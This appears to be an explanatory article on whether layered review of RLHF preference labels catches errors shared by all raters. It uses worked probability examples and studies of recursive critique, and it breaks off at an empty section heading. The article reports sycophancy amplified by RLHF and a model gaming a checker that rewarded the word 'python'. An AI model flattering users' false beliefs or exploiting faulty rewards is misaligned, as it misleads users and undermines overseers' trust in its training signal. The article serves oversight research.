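# Whether reviewing the reviewers catches errors that all raters share

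## How human feedback is checked in layers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers rely on it for qualities that a program cannot easily test, such as whether an explanation is clear. The judgements come mostly from paid raters. Because raters make mistakes, many projects have a second person check the rater's work, and some have a third person check the second. All three often come from one pool of workers with the same training and habits, so they may make the same mistakes, which the third check is less likely to catch.

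Training has three steps. Raters read a prompt with two or more answers and mark which is better, or grade each one. Developers then train a reward model on those labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of the answers that the reward model scores.

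Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, a project on Chinese-language reward models, train on the following loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

Here x is the prompt, w the answer the rater preferred, l the answer the rater rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer already scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater mistakenly preferred an answer that scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores together and then reverses their order. The formula has no term for whether the label was right. Correct labels on similar items can outweigh a few scattered mistakes, but if most raters make the same mistake on one kind of item, it appears in the training data as a consistent preference.

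### One comparison, followed through the chain

Suppose a prompt writer, given a list of topics and a page of instructions, writes, "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres, and how should I change my cooking?" The writer may revise the prompt but does not see the answers. The work is usually judged by whether the prompt passes screening. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026), annotators wrote roughly 1,500 task instructions, and about 800 remained after their colleagues screened them. Many projects have no prompt writers and take prompts from logs of real conversations.

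Two models each produce an answer. Answer A is two sentences long and gives the boiling point as about 90 °C, with advice to boil pasta for a few minutes more. Answer B is half a page long and gives 95 °C, with headings, a rule for working out the boiling point and a table of cooking times. The correct figure is about 90 °C, so B is wrong on the one fact that matters, and its table is based on the wrong temperature.

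The rater sees the prompt, both answers and the project's guidelines. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, raters chose from six grades, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or selected "neither response is valid". They justified each choice in 10 to 50 words and could use a search engine but not a chatbot. In the invented example, the rater gives a first-pass label marking B as better and writes that it is more thorough.

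Raters at the contractor GlobalLogic who worked on Google's AI earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, citing the Guardian. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. micro1, a company that runs rating projects for AI developers, describes bonus schemes that pay, for instance, $5 a task for the first ten tasks and $15 a task up to the twentieth, and warns that they tempt people to rush. A rater on such a scheme has some reason to skip looking up the boiling point, even though it would take only a minute.

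A reviewer then checks the first-pass label, usually with that label in view. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to a widely used labelling tool, says a reviewer can accept the work, reject it, correct it directly, or leave a comment. Rejected work can go back to the rater. This is inspection of an existing label, rather than fresh labelling by someone who has not seen the first label. HumanSignal does ask reviewers to evaluate each task as if they were labelling it from scratch, including every statement of fact. But the reviewer's dashboard shows reviews submitted, time spent, and the ratio of accepted, fixed and rejected tasks, and a reviewer can do well on all of these and still be wrong. In the invented example, the reviewer finds the rater's reason sensible and accepts the label.

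The meta-reviewer checks the reviewer's judgement. HumanSignal says a secondary review can serve as a final audit or as the deciding vote when rater and reviewer disagree. In the invented example, the meta-reviewer sees the prompt, both answers, the label, the rater's reason and the reviewer's acceptance, and may let the label stand, overturn it or send it back. The meta-reviewer also finds B more thorough, so the wrong label goes into the training data with three approvals.

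A meta-reviewer who comes from the same pool as the raters may share their habits. A typical micro1 team has ten annotators, five reviewers and one lead, who is often a senior reviewer. The team moves from project to project as a unit, and management can reward leads for improving the team's figures. At HumanSignal too, annotators move up to the "reviewer tier", where a lead or veteran reviewer introduces them to the work. Raters, reviewers and meta-reviewers in such an arrangement form one rater population, meaning a pool with common training, guidelines, tools and habits. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one vendor tended to give strong verdicts while raters from another hedged. Shared habits may explain the difference, but easier prompts could too.

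### What projects have published about their layers

Wen and colleagues give the fullest public account of a long chain of checks. They employed 29 professional annotators. Two annotators labelled each item independently and had to reach 90 per cent agreement, discussing any differences to seek a consensus based on the guidelines. Unresolved disputes went to a data delivery team, then to an operations team, then to the algorithm developers. The delivery and operations teams also each checked 30 per cent of the finished labels, and the research team validated the final results. If both teams drew their samples at random from the whole set, about 9 per cent of labels got both checks and about 49 per cent got neither before the final validation.

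It is unclear whether those reviewers saw the earlier label. Wen and colleagues call the reviews "single-blind" without defining the term, and say they chose this method because they had too few experienced reviewers. They also mixed items with known answers into the reviewers' queue. But the teams settled those answers by discussion among themselves, so a misconception that all the teams shared could end up in the answer key.

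Sun and colleagues use the word "meta-review" for something narrower. They collected 1,128 recordings of AI agents operating computers and had three annotators independently judge each one a success or a failure. Unanimous verdicts, 75 per cent of the total, became final at once. Only the 282 recordings that split the annotators went to meta-review, where two senior researchers examined each one together, using the annotators' written reasons. This layer therefore settles disagreements but misses any recording that fooled all three annotators. The labels are also for testing AI judges, not for training a model. In a later pass over 373 candidates for a harder subset, senior reviewers corrected 18 labels that were plainly wrong. At most 282 of those candidates can have split the annotators, so the pass must have included some unanimous verdicts, but the 18 corrections are given only as a total,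 so it is unclear how many of those labels had been unanimous.

Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent labels for each item and kept the three closest together. They describe no chain of reviewers. For *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset on the quality of night-time photographs, annotators corrected labels that AI models had filled in, a senior annotator handled disputes, and a random 10 per cent got a second audit. Reviewers in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) also see a model's suggested label, but they have to pick a label themselves instead of clicking "approve", to guard against anchoring, the tendency to favour an answer already on the screen.

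All of these are research projects. No large laboratory appears to have published how many people check each label behind its commercial models, what those people see, or how it scores and pays them. Companies disclose little in general. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that they averaged 40 points out of 100 on a transparency index, with gaps in what they reveal about data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into building a model. Even headcounts are private, and The Nation (2025) could offer only an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors.

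### Two kinds of error, and why agreement cannot separate them

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) re-examined a well-known public set of Anthropic's preference labels. In one item, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer recommends a dog bed and toys. The other suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs. The rater marked the second answer as better, but all eight reward models in the study scored the first one higher. This looks like an idiosyncratic error, meaning a mistake by one rater that most others would not make on the same item. Such errors are common enough to matter. Where a label contradicted all eight models and a majority of three new annotators also rejected it, 64 per cent of the cases were plain mislabelling that almost any attentive second person would catch.

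The boiling-point item illustrates a shared error, a mistake that most of the population would make on the same item. The error comes from a habit of taking length and tidy formatting as signs of accuracy. Such a habit is a blind spot, meaning a standing source of shared errors. Wen and colleagues found a similar but milder habit in their own annotators, who tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Favouring length can be reasonable because a longer answer often contains more, but it leads to errors on items where the extra material is false.

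Some disagreements between raters involve no error. Yeh and colleagues describe requests for travel tips where one answer suggests shopping, the other suggests a zoo, and the better one depends on the user's hobbies. *Users as Annotators* (2025) acknowledges that preference data often has no true label. Raters can therefore share an error only on items where the facts and the guidelines together determine the right answer.

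Projects usually judge their labels by how often raters agree, because agreement is easy to compute. The common statistic, kappa, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of students compare answers to 720 prompts and got a kappa of 0.40. When they left out the items with the widest disagreement, kappa rose to 0.64 without anyone changing a label. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, which they attribute partly to removing outlying labels and items with large disagreements. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators began at 63 per cent agreement and reached about 85 per cent after discussing their differences. The discussion may have brought out facts that someone had missed, or the most confident person may have prevailed, and the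 agreement rate can't distinguish between the two.

Raters who share the same mistakes can agree more often than raters who don't, without being more accurate. Suppose two raters each choose the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 per cent of items, and when they agree they are right about 94 per cent of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every item but are still right only 80 per cent of the time. An agreement statistic ranks the second pair higher, even though their agreement doesn't help identify which labels are wrong. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that AI raters agreed with each other more than the students did, and suggest that this may indicate bias and a lack of diversity.

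### What the meta-reviewer's verdict can add

The question can now be put exactly. Given the first-pass label and the first review, how much should the meta-reviewer's verdict change anyone's belief about which answer is better? Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(verdict | label right) / P(verdict | label wrong)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label which has passed one review is right 80 per cent of the time. A meta-reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the right labels and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, of these labels that have already been reviewed, adds very little. Approval raises the probability that a label is right from 80 to 81 per cent, and an objection lowers it only to 67. If the meta-reviewer approved just 30 per cent of the wrong labels, approval would raise the probability to 93 per cent and an objection would lower it to 22.

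The answer depends on how often a meta-reviewer approves wrong labels, and that rate has to be measured on wrong labels that a reviewer has already approved. These are not a random sample of wrong labels. The reviewer has removed many of the slips like the one about the dog, so a larger share of the remaining errors are like the one about the boiling point. A meta-reviewer's success at catching wrong labels in general could therefore overstate their success at catching the ones that reach them.

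A poor result on this measure would not make the layer worthless, because projects also use it for purposes other than correcting single items, such as deterring careless work. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators explained their choices in 28 per cent of cases, trained auditors and the vendor's managers graded the explanations, and the project removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones or who pasted in text. Wen and colleagues apply similar pressure to reviewers by letting a later stage reject work that an earlier stage approved, which gives reviewers a reason to check carefully.

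Upper layers also train people and keep the rules uniform. Reviewers at HumanSignal leave comments explaining to annotators what went wrong, and they report guidelines that several people have misread. The guide's example is a prompt that asks for "a handful of ideas". Raters will disagree about how many that is, and reviewers will grade similar answers differently until a lead decides. Grading then becomes consistent, whichever number the lead picks.

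## The case that shared errors pass through every layer

Reviewers can object only to mistakes they recognize. The wrong boiling-point label got past three people who all took length as a sign of accuracy, and a fourth from the same pool would probably have approved it too. Careful, skilled reviewers can catch most slips and still miss nearly all the shared errors.

An invented example shows the effect on the totals. Out of 1,000 first-pass labels, 80 have idiosyncratic errors and 40 have shared errors. Each checker catches 80 per cent of the idiosyncratic errors that reach them and 5 per cent of the shared ones. Checkers correct every error they catch and introduce no new ones.

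| Stage | Idiosyncratic errors left | Shared errors left | All errors left | Shared errors as a proportion of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 80 | 40 | 120 | 33% |
| After review | 16 | 38 | 54 | 70% |
| After meta-review | 3 | 36 | 39 | 92% |
| After a third check | 1 | 34 | 35 | 98% |

Review corrects 66 labels, meta-review about 15 and the third check about 4. Almost all of the 35 wrong labels that remain come from the same few habits, and at this rate it would take 14 checks to halve the number of shared errors. A developer who counts corrections could see the number falling and wrongly conclude that the data is nearly clean.

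The example also assumes that reviewers never make false objections, but real reviewers sometimes report faults that aren't there. After the first review, 946 of the 1,000 labels are right. A meta-reviewer who wrongly overturned 2 per cent of those would introduce about 19 errors while correcting about 15.

### How little an approval proves

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose reviewers approve 98 per cent of correct labels and 95 per cent of labels with a shared error. An approval then multiplies the odds that a label is correct, rather than carrying a shared error, by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. This would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 50.8 per cent. Ten approvals, each as informative as the first, would raise it only to about 58 per cent. If the same reviewers approve only 20 per cent of labels with idiosyncratic errors, one approval multiplies the odds that a label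 is correct, rather than carrying such an error, by 4.9, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 83 per cent.

An objection is more informative and lowers a 50 per cent chance to 29 per cent. But reviewers object to only 3.5 per cent of labels in such an evenly divided set, and the developer learns almost nothing about the rest.

Conditional mutual information combines approvals and objections into one average figure:

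I(Y; M | L, R) = H(Y | L, R) − H(Y | L, R, M)

Y is which answer is really better, L is the first-pass label, R is the reviewer's verdict and M is the meta-reviewer's verdict. The vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a question with two equally likely answers and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Y | L, R) is the average uncertainty about the better answer once the label and the reviewer's verdict are known, and H(Y | L, R, M) is the average uncertainty once the meta-reviewer's verdict is also known. The difference, I, is how much the meta-reviewer's verdict reduces the uncertainty on average.

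If the odds are even after the first review and the meta-reviewer approves 98 per cent of correct labels and 95 per cent of wrong ones, I is about 0.005 bits, or half a per cent of the remaining uncertainty. If the meta-reviewer approves only 20 per cent of the wrong labels, I is about 0.54 bits, more than a hundred times as much. I is zero when the meta-reviewer approves correct and wrong labels at the same rate.

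Developers who don't allow for shared errors will be far too confident in a label that several raters approve. If they assume that each approval multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4.9, three approvals raise its probability from 50 to 99 per cent. For labels that may carry a shared error, the correct figure is about 52 per cent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that if the shared bias is strong enough, counting approvals this way leads to near-certainty about a wrong label.

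### Condorcet's theorem and votes with a common cause

A classical reason for thinking that several approvals must be worth much more than one comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 99 per cent.

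People who don't influence one another's votes can still make the same mistakes if something else affects them all, so their votes aren't necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. Raters on one project read the same two answers under the same guidelines, often with the same software and deadlines. If one of them gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too.

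The effect can be large even when average accuracy stays the same. For example, each rater might be right 90 per cent of the time on seven items out of eight, but only 10 per cent of the time on the eighth, where the worse answer is longer and tidier. Each rater's average would still be 80 per cent.

| Number of raters voting | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if one item in eight misleads |
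|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% |
| 11 | 99% | 87% |
| No limit | 100% | 87.5% |

Accuracy stops at 87.5 per cent because that is the proportion of items that don't mislead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem of this kind, in which a very large group is only "as good as the facts" its members share. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can even reverse the majority's advantage. On the misleading items here, a single rater is right 10 per cent of the time, and a majority of three is right less than 3 per cent of the time.

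Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness when raters share errors. Three independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time would all be wrong on 0.8 per cent of items, but the misleading items raise this to 9 per cent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million items. This rises to about once in 2,000 items with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

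*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters to which a correlated group is equivalent:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ the correlation between any two of them. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Weak correlation matters less in a review chain, because it reduces n_eff only slightly when the group is small. A third person raises n_eff from 1.8 to 2.5 at a correlation of 0.1, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 at 0.5. However, n_eff measures only how tightly the group's votes cluster, and on a misleading item they may cluster around the wrong answer.

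A developer who trusts a label more because three people have approved it relies on the same independence condition as someone who trusts a unanimous vote of three. This is true even though a meta-reviewer, unlike a voter in a majority vote, can overrule the two people below.

### What training does with a consistent mistake

If a shared error did no more damage than a scattered one, 35 wrong labels in 1,000 might be tolerable. The argument is that it does more damage, because a reward model partly averages out scattered errors but learns consistent ones. With the standard loss, a reward model that fits its data perfectly gives two answers, a and b, scores that satisfy

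r(x, a) − r(x, b) = log( p / (1 − p) )

where x is the prompt, r the score, p the proportion of labels that prefer a to b, and log the natural logarithm. If 90 per cent of labels prefer the better answer, it scores 2.2 points higher. Random mistakes that flip a fifth of the labels lower p to 74 per cent and the gap to about 1.0, but the better answer still comes out ahead. If 90 per cent of raters share the mistake, the gap is 2.2 points in favour of the worse answer. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only make the reward model's estimate of that wrong gap more precise.

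Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random mistakes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.80 for accuracy on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 0.76 when half were. When all the labels were random, accuracy fell to 0.53, close to chance. Accuracy also held steady under a systematic shift in the labels, but this does not show that reward models tolerate every shared error. The labels were grades, and a shift along the grading scale, such as calling every difference stronger than it is, need not change which answer ranks higher, as a shared preference for the worse answer does.

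A bias much smaller than 90 per cent can matter once developers optimise a language model against the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions affect raters' judgement. Their numbers are illustrative and not drawn from real raters. In their example, 20 per cent of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to favour a certain style of answer. This shifts an even preference across all labels to 53 to 47, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.12 points. The shift occurs even if the affected raters judge independently, because they all deviate in the same direction. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it makes the data less precise and the bias harder to measure.

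Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, optimisation multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. Two answers that the model was equally likely to give would then appear 77 and 23 per cent of the time, so a three-point tilt among the raters would become a 27-point tilt in the model's answers.

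Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result. They study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, and show that optimisation increases it when the reward model's highest scores go disproportionately to answers that agree with the user. They suggest that raters might produce such a reward model because they find agreement more supportive, even when they know the belief is false, or because they hold the false belief themselves. In the second case, reviewers who also hold the belief would have no reason to object.

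Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. They added users' mistaken suggestions to factual questions, generated 64 answers that agreed with each mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had. This is good evidence that optimisation magnifies a reward model's existing bias in either direction. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the study started from finished reward models and did not trace the bias to particular labels. The proofs also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

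Favoring longer answers, the habit in the boiling-point example, can also pass through the layers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of answers that differ in a superficial feature, such as a concise answer and the same answer padded with redundant phrases. It concludes that standard training magnifies small patterns in the labels into preferences that people don't hold.

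A consistent error does more damage if the language model can learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, such as programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that rewarded something the model could easily produce sometimes ruined it. In one study the survey covers, Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python". The model solved 0.6 per cent of simple arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6 per cent when trained with a sound checker. Consistent errors that the model could not exploit had much the same effect as random errors.

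These studies concern programs and AI judges, but the same distinction probably applies to human raters. If raters share a preference for longer answers, it affects a model's behaviour on every topic, because the model can make almost any answer longer. If they share a false belief about the boiling point of water, the model has much less to exploit, because the belief matters only for questions where that fact comes up. The claim that shared errors do more harm in training is therefore strong for preferences about style and weaker for isolated misconceptions.

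Random errors can also do harm. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used a language model to simulate raters and studied overoptimisation, the point at which scores from the reward model keep rising while the answers get worse. Random label flips caused most of it, and without them the answers kept improving as the reward model chose from more candidates. This is probably because random errors don't cancel perfectly in a limited dataset, so the reward model overrates some answers by accident, and choosing from many candidates tends to pick those answers. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), random errors at the human labellers' rate of 5 to 10 per cent had little effect in most games but did serious harm in one. An extra layer of review therefore helps by removing random errors, but a developer can also reduce their effect by collecting more labels, which does nothing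 for shared errors.

### What the argument assumes

The worked example depends heavily on the 5 per cent catch rate, but the rate could be much higher. A shared error is one that most of the population would make, and "most" could mean 60 per cent or 99. If 60 per cent of a pool would choose the longer, wrong answer, a reviewer from that pool who judged the item from scratch would catch the error 40 per cent of the time. The catch rate would be as low as 5 per cent only if nearly everyone made the mistake or reviewers tended to accept the label in front of them.

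Changing only the catch rate for shared errors gives the following totals, again out of 1,000 labels with 120 errors at the start.

| Shared errors caught at each check | Errors after review | After meta-review | After a third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 43 | 41 |
| 5% | 54 | 39 | 35 |
| 20% | 48 | 29 | 21 |
| 40% | 40 | 18 | 9 |

If each reviewer catches 20 per cent of shared errors, most get past any one reviewer, but three checks remove about half of them. A low catch rate therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that extra layers remove shared errors slowly. To support the claim that these errors pass through every layer, the rate would have to be near zero.

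The table's figures for the later layers are optimistic, however, because they were calculated as if each layer catches the same proportion of the remaining errors. An average of 20 per cent could instead mean that every rater would notice the same 8 of the 40 shared errors and none would notice the other 32. Review would then remove those 8, and meta-review would remove none. Only measurement can show how far raters' mistakes overlap.

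A single catch can also help people find other errors, which a count of individual labels leaves out. Even at a 5 per cent catch rate, a meta-reviewer who faces 38 shared errors has an 86 per cent chance of catching at least one, if the catches are independent. Suppose all 38 errors come from the habit of favouring long answers. Correcting one label leaves the other 37 wrong. But if the project treats the catch as a sign of a wider problem, the meta-reviewer can ask why two people approved the label and tell the developers. They can then search for other items where a long answer beat a short one and have someone check the facts.

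The argument also assumes that the layers don't differ in skill, time or information. Condorcet's theorem makes a similar assumption about skill, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without it a larger group can do worse than a smaller one, because new members may be less able than the existing ones. In a review chain, differences in skill can help, since the last person's verdict stands and that person may be the most able. In some research projects the top layer does differ from the bottom, as when senior researchers settled disputes for Sun and colleagues. A lead promoted from among a rating company's reviewers may be more careful than they are, but has spent longer working with the same habits.

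Even when meta-reviewers come from the same pool as the raters, having more time or information could help them catch shared errors. If raters get the boiling point wrong because a bonus scheme tempts them to rush, a meta-reviewer with the same training but fewer items to check, hourly pay and an instruction to verify every figure could still find the mistake. Shared errors caused by haste are easier to remove this way than those caused by a false belief, because someone who is sure that water boils at 95 °C at 3,000 metres sees no need to check.

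## The case that judging a review is easier than making one

People can often check work that they could not have produced. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 may require trying 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. RLHF depends on this difference, since a rater can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

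A review is itself a piece of work, with claims and reasons, so checking one should be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in detail in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, a separate study from *Cheems* with some of the same authors. They call a review a "critique" and a meta-review a "critique of critique". In their example, reviewing a long mathematical proof means going through every step, whereas someone who reads a review of the proof already knows which steps matter. They compare this to a manager who judges subordinates' assessments without redoing the work. They also suggest that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one alone, and that higher levels of critique shift attention from details to general principles.

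They expect the same to hold at each further level, so that a review of a meta-review would be easier still. People could then supervise an AI system whose work they can't judge directly, by judging reviews of its reviews.

If they are right, the catch rates in the examples of shared errors may be too low. In those examples, the meta-reviewer looks at the item much as the reviewer did, but a good review changes what the next person looks at. Suppose the reviewer of the boiling-point item had written, "B gives 95 °C, but the figure at 3,000 metres is about 90." A meta-reviewer who would never have thought to check the temperature could look it up in a minute and agree. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people evaluating summaries found flaws much more often when they saw critiques written by a model.

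The arithmetic example also shows where the argument is weaker. Suppose someone claims, correctly, that 8,053 has no factors other than itself and 1. There is no pair of numbers to multiply, so a person without special methods has to try 24 primes, the same work as looking for factors in the first place. An approving review is this kind of claim because it asserts that no serious fault exists. In the boiling-point chain, the reviewer approved the label, so the meta-reviewer had no objection to look up and would have had to check half a page of text to find the mistake.

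### A test with 32 people from one pool

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full time as annotators. Twenty-two had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and ten in the liberal arts. They worked on multiple-choice questions in five subjects, with 64 questions in each: English reading, Chinese reading, school mathematics, figure puzzles, and the reasoning parts of China's civil service examination. All the questions had standard answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Participants had up to 20 minutes for each question at each level, could not consult outside sources, and had to write out their reasoning.

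Each participant worked at several levels, with random assignments. The reviewers and meta-reviewers therefore came from the same pool as the people they were checking, as in many rating projects.

Each reviewer read two people's answers to a question, with their reasons, and then answered it themselves. Each meta-reviewer read the question, the two answers and two reviews, and then answered the question too. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level. The last column is for a simple vote that takes about as much work as one meta-review.

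| Subject | One answer | One review | One meta-review | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at every step in every subject, and the average went from 64 to 76 to 80 per cent. In all five subjects, meta-reviewers were more confident than the people who answered the questions. They also worked faster, except in mathematics, where they took about a minute longer.

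But each level also had more information. A meta-review draws on two answers and two reviews, so it takes five people's work. The researchers compared it with two other ways to use five people. In one, five people each answer the question alone and the majority answer wins. In the other, three people review the same two answers and vote. The meta-review's lead over the better of these two votes ranges from 0 to 4 percentage points. The largest lead, in mathematics, is fewer than three questions out of 64. Chance could easily produce leads of this size, although the meta-review never fell behind, which is some evidence in its favor.

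On average, a vote among five separate answers was right 76 per cent of the time, a vote among three reviews 79 per cent, and one meta-review 80 per cent. Most of the rise from 64 to 80 per cent therefore comes from using more people. Having someone judge the reviews rather than write another adds between one and two points.

Wen and colleagues also compare the meta-review with a "naive" vote, which counts the two answers and two reviews below the meta-review and breaks ties at random. In mathematics the vote was right 81 per cent of the time and the meta-review 91 per cent, which they take as evidence that meta-reviewers contribute new insight. But the vote is a weak baseline, because it gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate reviews. It did slightly worse than a single review, which was right 82.5 per cent of the time.

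The researchers added another level in two subjects. Accuracy rose again, from 61 to 67 per cent in English reading and from 91 to 94 per cent in mathematics. This beat the best vote for equal effort by about 4 points in English reading and 3 in mathematics, or two or three questions in each subject. These results count against the claim that extra layers from a single pool add nothing. They are weaker evidence about shared errors, because a meta-reviewer can improve accuracy without correcting any.

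Suppose out of 100 mathematics questions, both reviews are right on 74, only one is right on 17 and neither is right on 9. A review is then right 82.5 per cent of the time on average, as in the experiment. A meta-reviewer who always picks the right side of a disagreement, but never notices a mistake that both reviewers made, would be right on 91 questions, which is almost exactly what Wen and colleagues found. The split is invented and the true one may differ, but it shows that settling disagreements could account for the whole gain.

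Many review chains would give the meta-reviewer fewer disagreements to settle than the experiment did, because the experiment had two people working independently at each level below the meta-reviewer. A chain with one rater and one reviewer produces a disagreement only when the reviewer objects. If both make the same mistake, the meta-reviewer sees them agree and may feel more confident as a result.

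### Adding levels to an AI system's reviews

The argument matters most when people can't do the original work well, so Wen and colleagues also had the same participants judge AI answers on harder questions. They used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with about 7 billion and about 72 billion parameters. Without help, the participants were right on 44 per cent of the mathematics questions and 34 per cent of the English ones.

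Seeing the AI answers made participants much more accurate. On mathematics with the larger model, their accuracy rose from 44 to 69 per cent. The model alone was right 63 per cent of the time, so they were not just copying it. Their accuracy rose to 70 per cent when they judged the model's reviews of its own answers.

When the model added another level and participants judged its meta-reviews, their accuracy fell in three of the four settings. It fell from 70 to 66 per cent in mathematics with the larger model, from 56 to 55 in mathematics with the smaller one, and from 67 to 64 in English with the smaller one. In that last setting, participants did slightly worse than if they had accepted all the model's meta-reviews. The falls are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't fit the prediction that each level makes the task easier.

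A possible reason is that everything the participants read came from one model. In the test with people only, each new level added another person's thinking, but here it added more text from the model that had answered the question, and that model could repeat its mistake in more detail.

### When everything below is wrong

Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring shared errors with an experiment that used only AI models. They had the models answer questions, review pairs of answers, and then review the reviews. They sorted the results by whether the two inputs were right or wrong. If both are wrong, the model can't pick the correct answer from them and has to find it itself.

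Gemma2 9B, a small model from Google, found the right answer in 13.6 per cent of such cases at review, 4.8 per cent at meta-review and 2.7 per cent at the level above. Qwen2.5 14B found it in between 1 and 2 per cent at all three levels. These rates are close to the pessimistic catch rates that the argument about shared errors depends on.

Wen and colleagues explain what "both wrong" means only for the first of these levels, where the inputs are two answers. At higher levels it presumably means that both of the reviews being judged are wrong. Those cases would be harder, because the reviewers have already had a chance to correct the easier mistakes, so some fall in the rate is to be expected. If "both wrong" still referred to the original answers, the result would reflect worse on the models, because reviewers at later levels would be discarding corrections made at earlier ones.

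The models' overall accuracy followed a similar course. Gemma2's accuracy on a set of questions it found hard rose from 22 per cent for answers to 33 for reviews, then stayed at about 32 for both higher levels. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on questions it found hard rose only from 35 to 37 per cent over all four levels. The instructions may have discouraged independent thought at the highest level. The example that the models received for that level justifies its verdict by citing the "consensus" among the reviewers and judges below.

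Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for newer models, which might do much better when both inputs are wrong. The breakdown also covers only models, so it doesn't give a catch rate for human meta-reviewers.

In the same study, Wen and colleagues had models review their own solutions to mathematics problems, passed the reviews to another model for a final verdict, and trained reward models on the verdicts. Using the self-reviews generally helped when the final judge was weaker than the model it was judging, but a stronger judge did better by looking at the solutions directly. They suggest that a weaker model's reviews can mislead a stronger judge. If something similar happens among people, a meta-reviewer who is much more capable than the reviewers should look at the item before reading their reviews.

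### How DeepSeek trained a meta-reviewer

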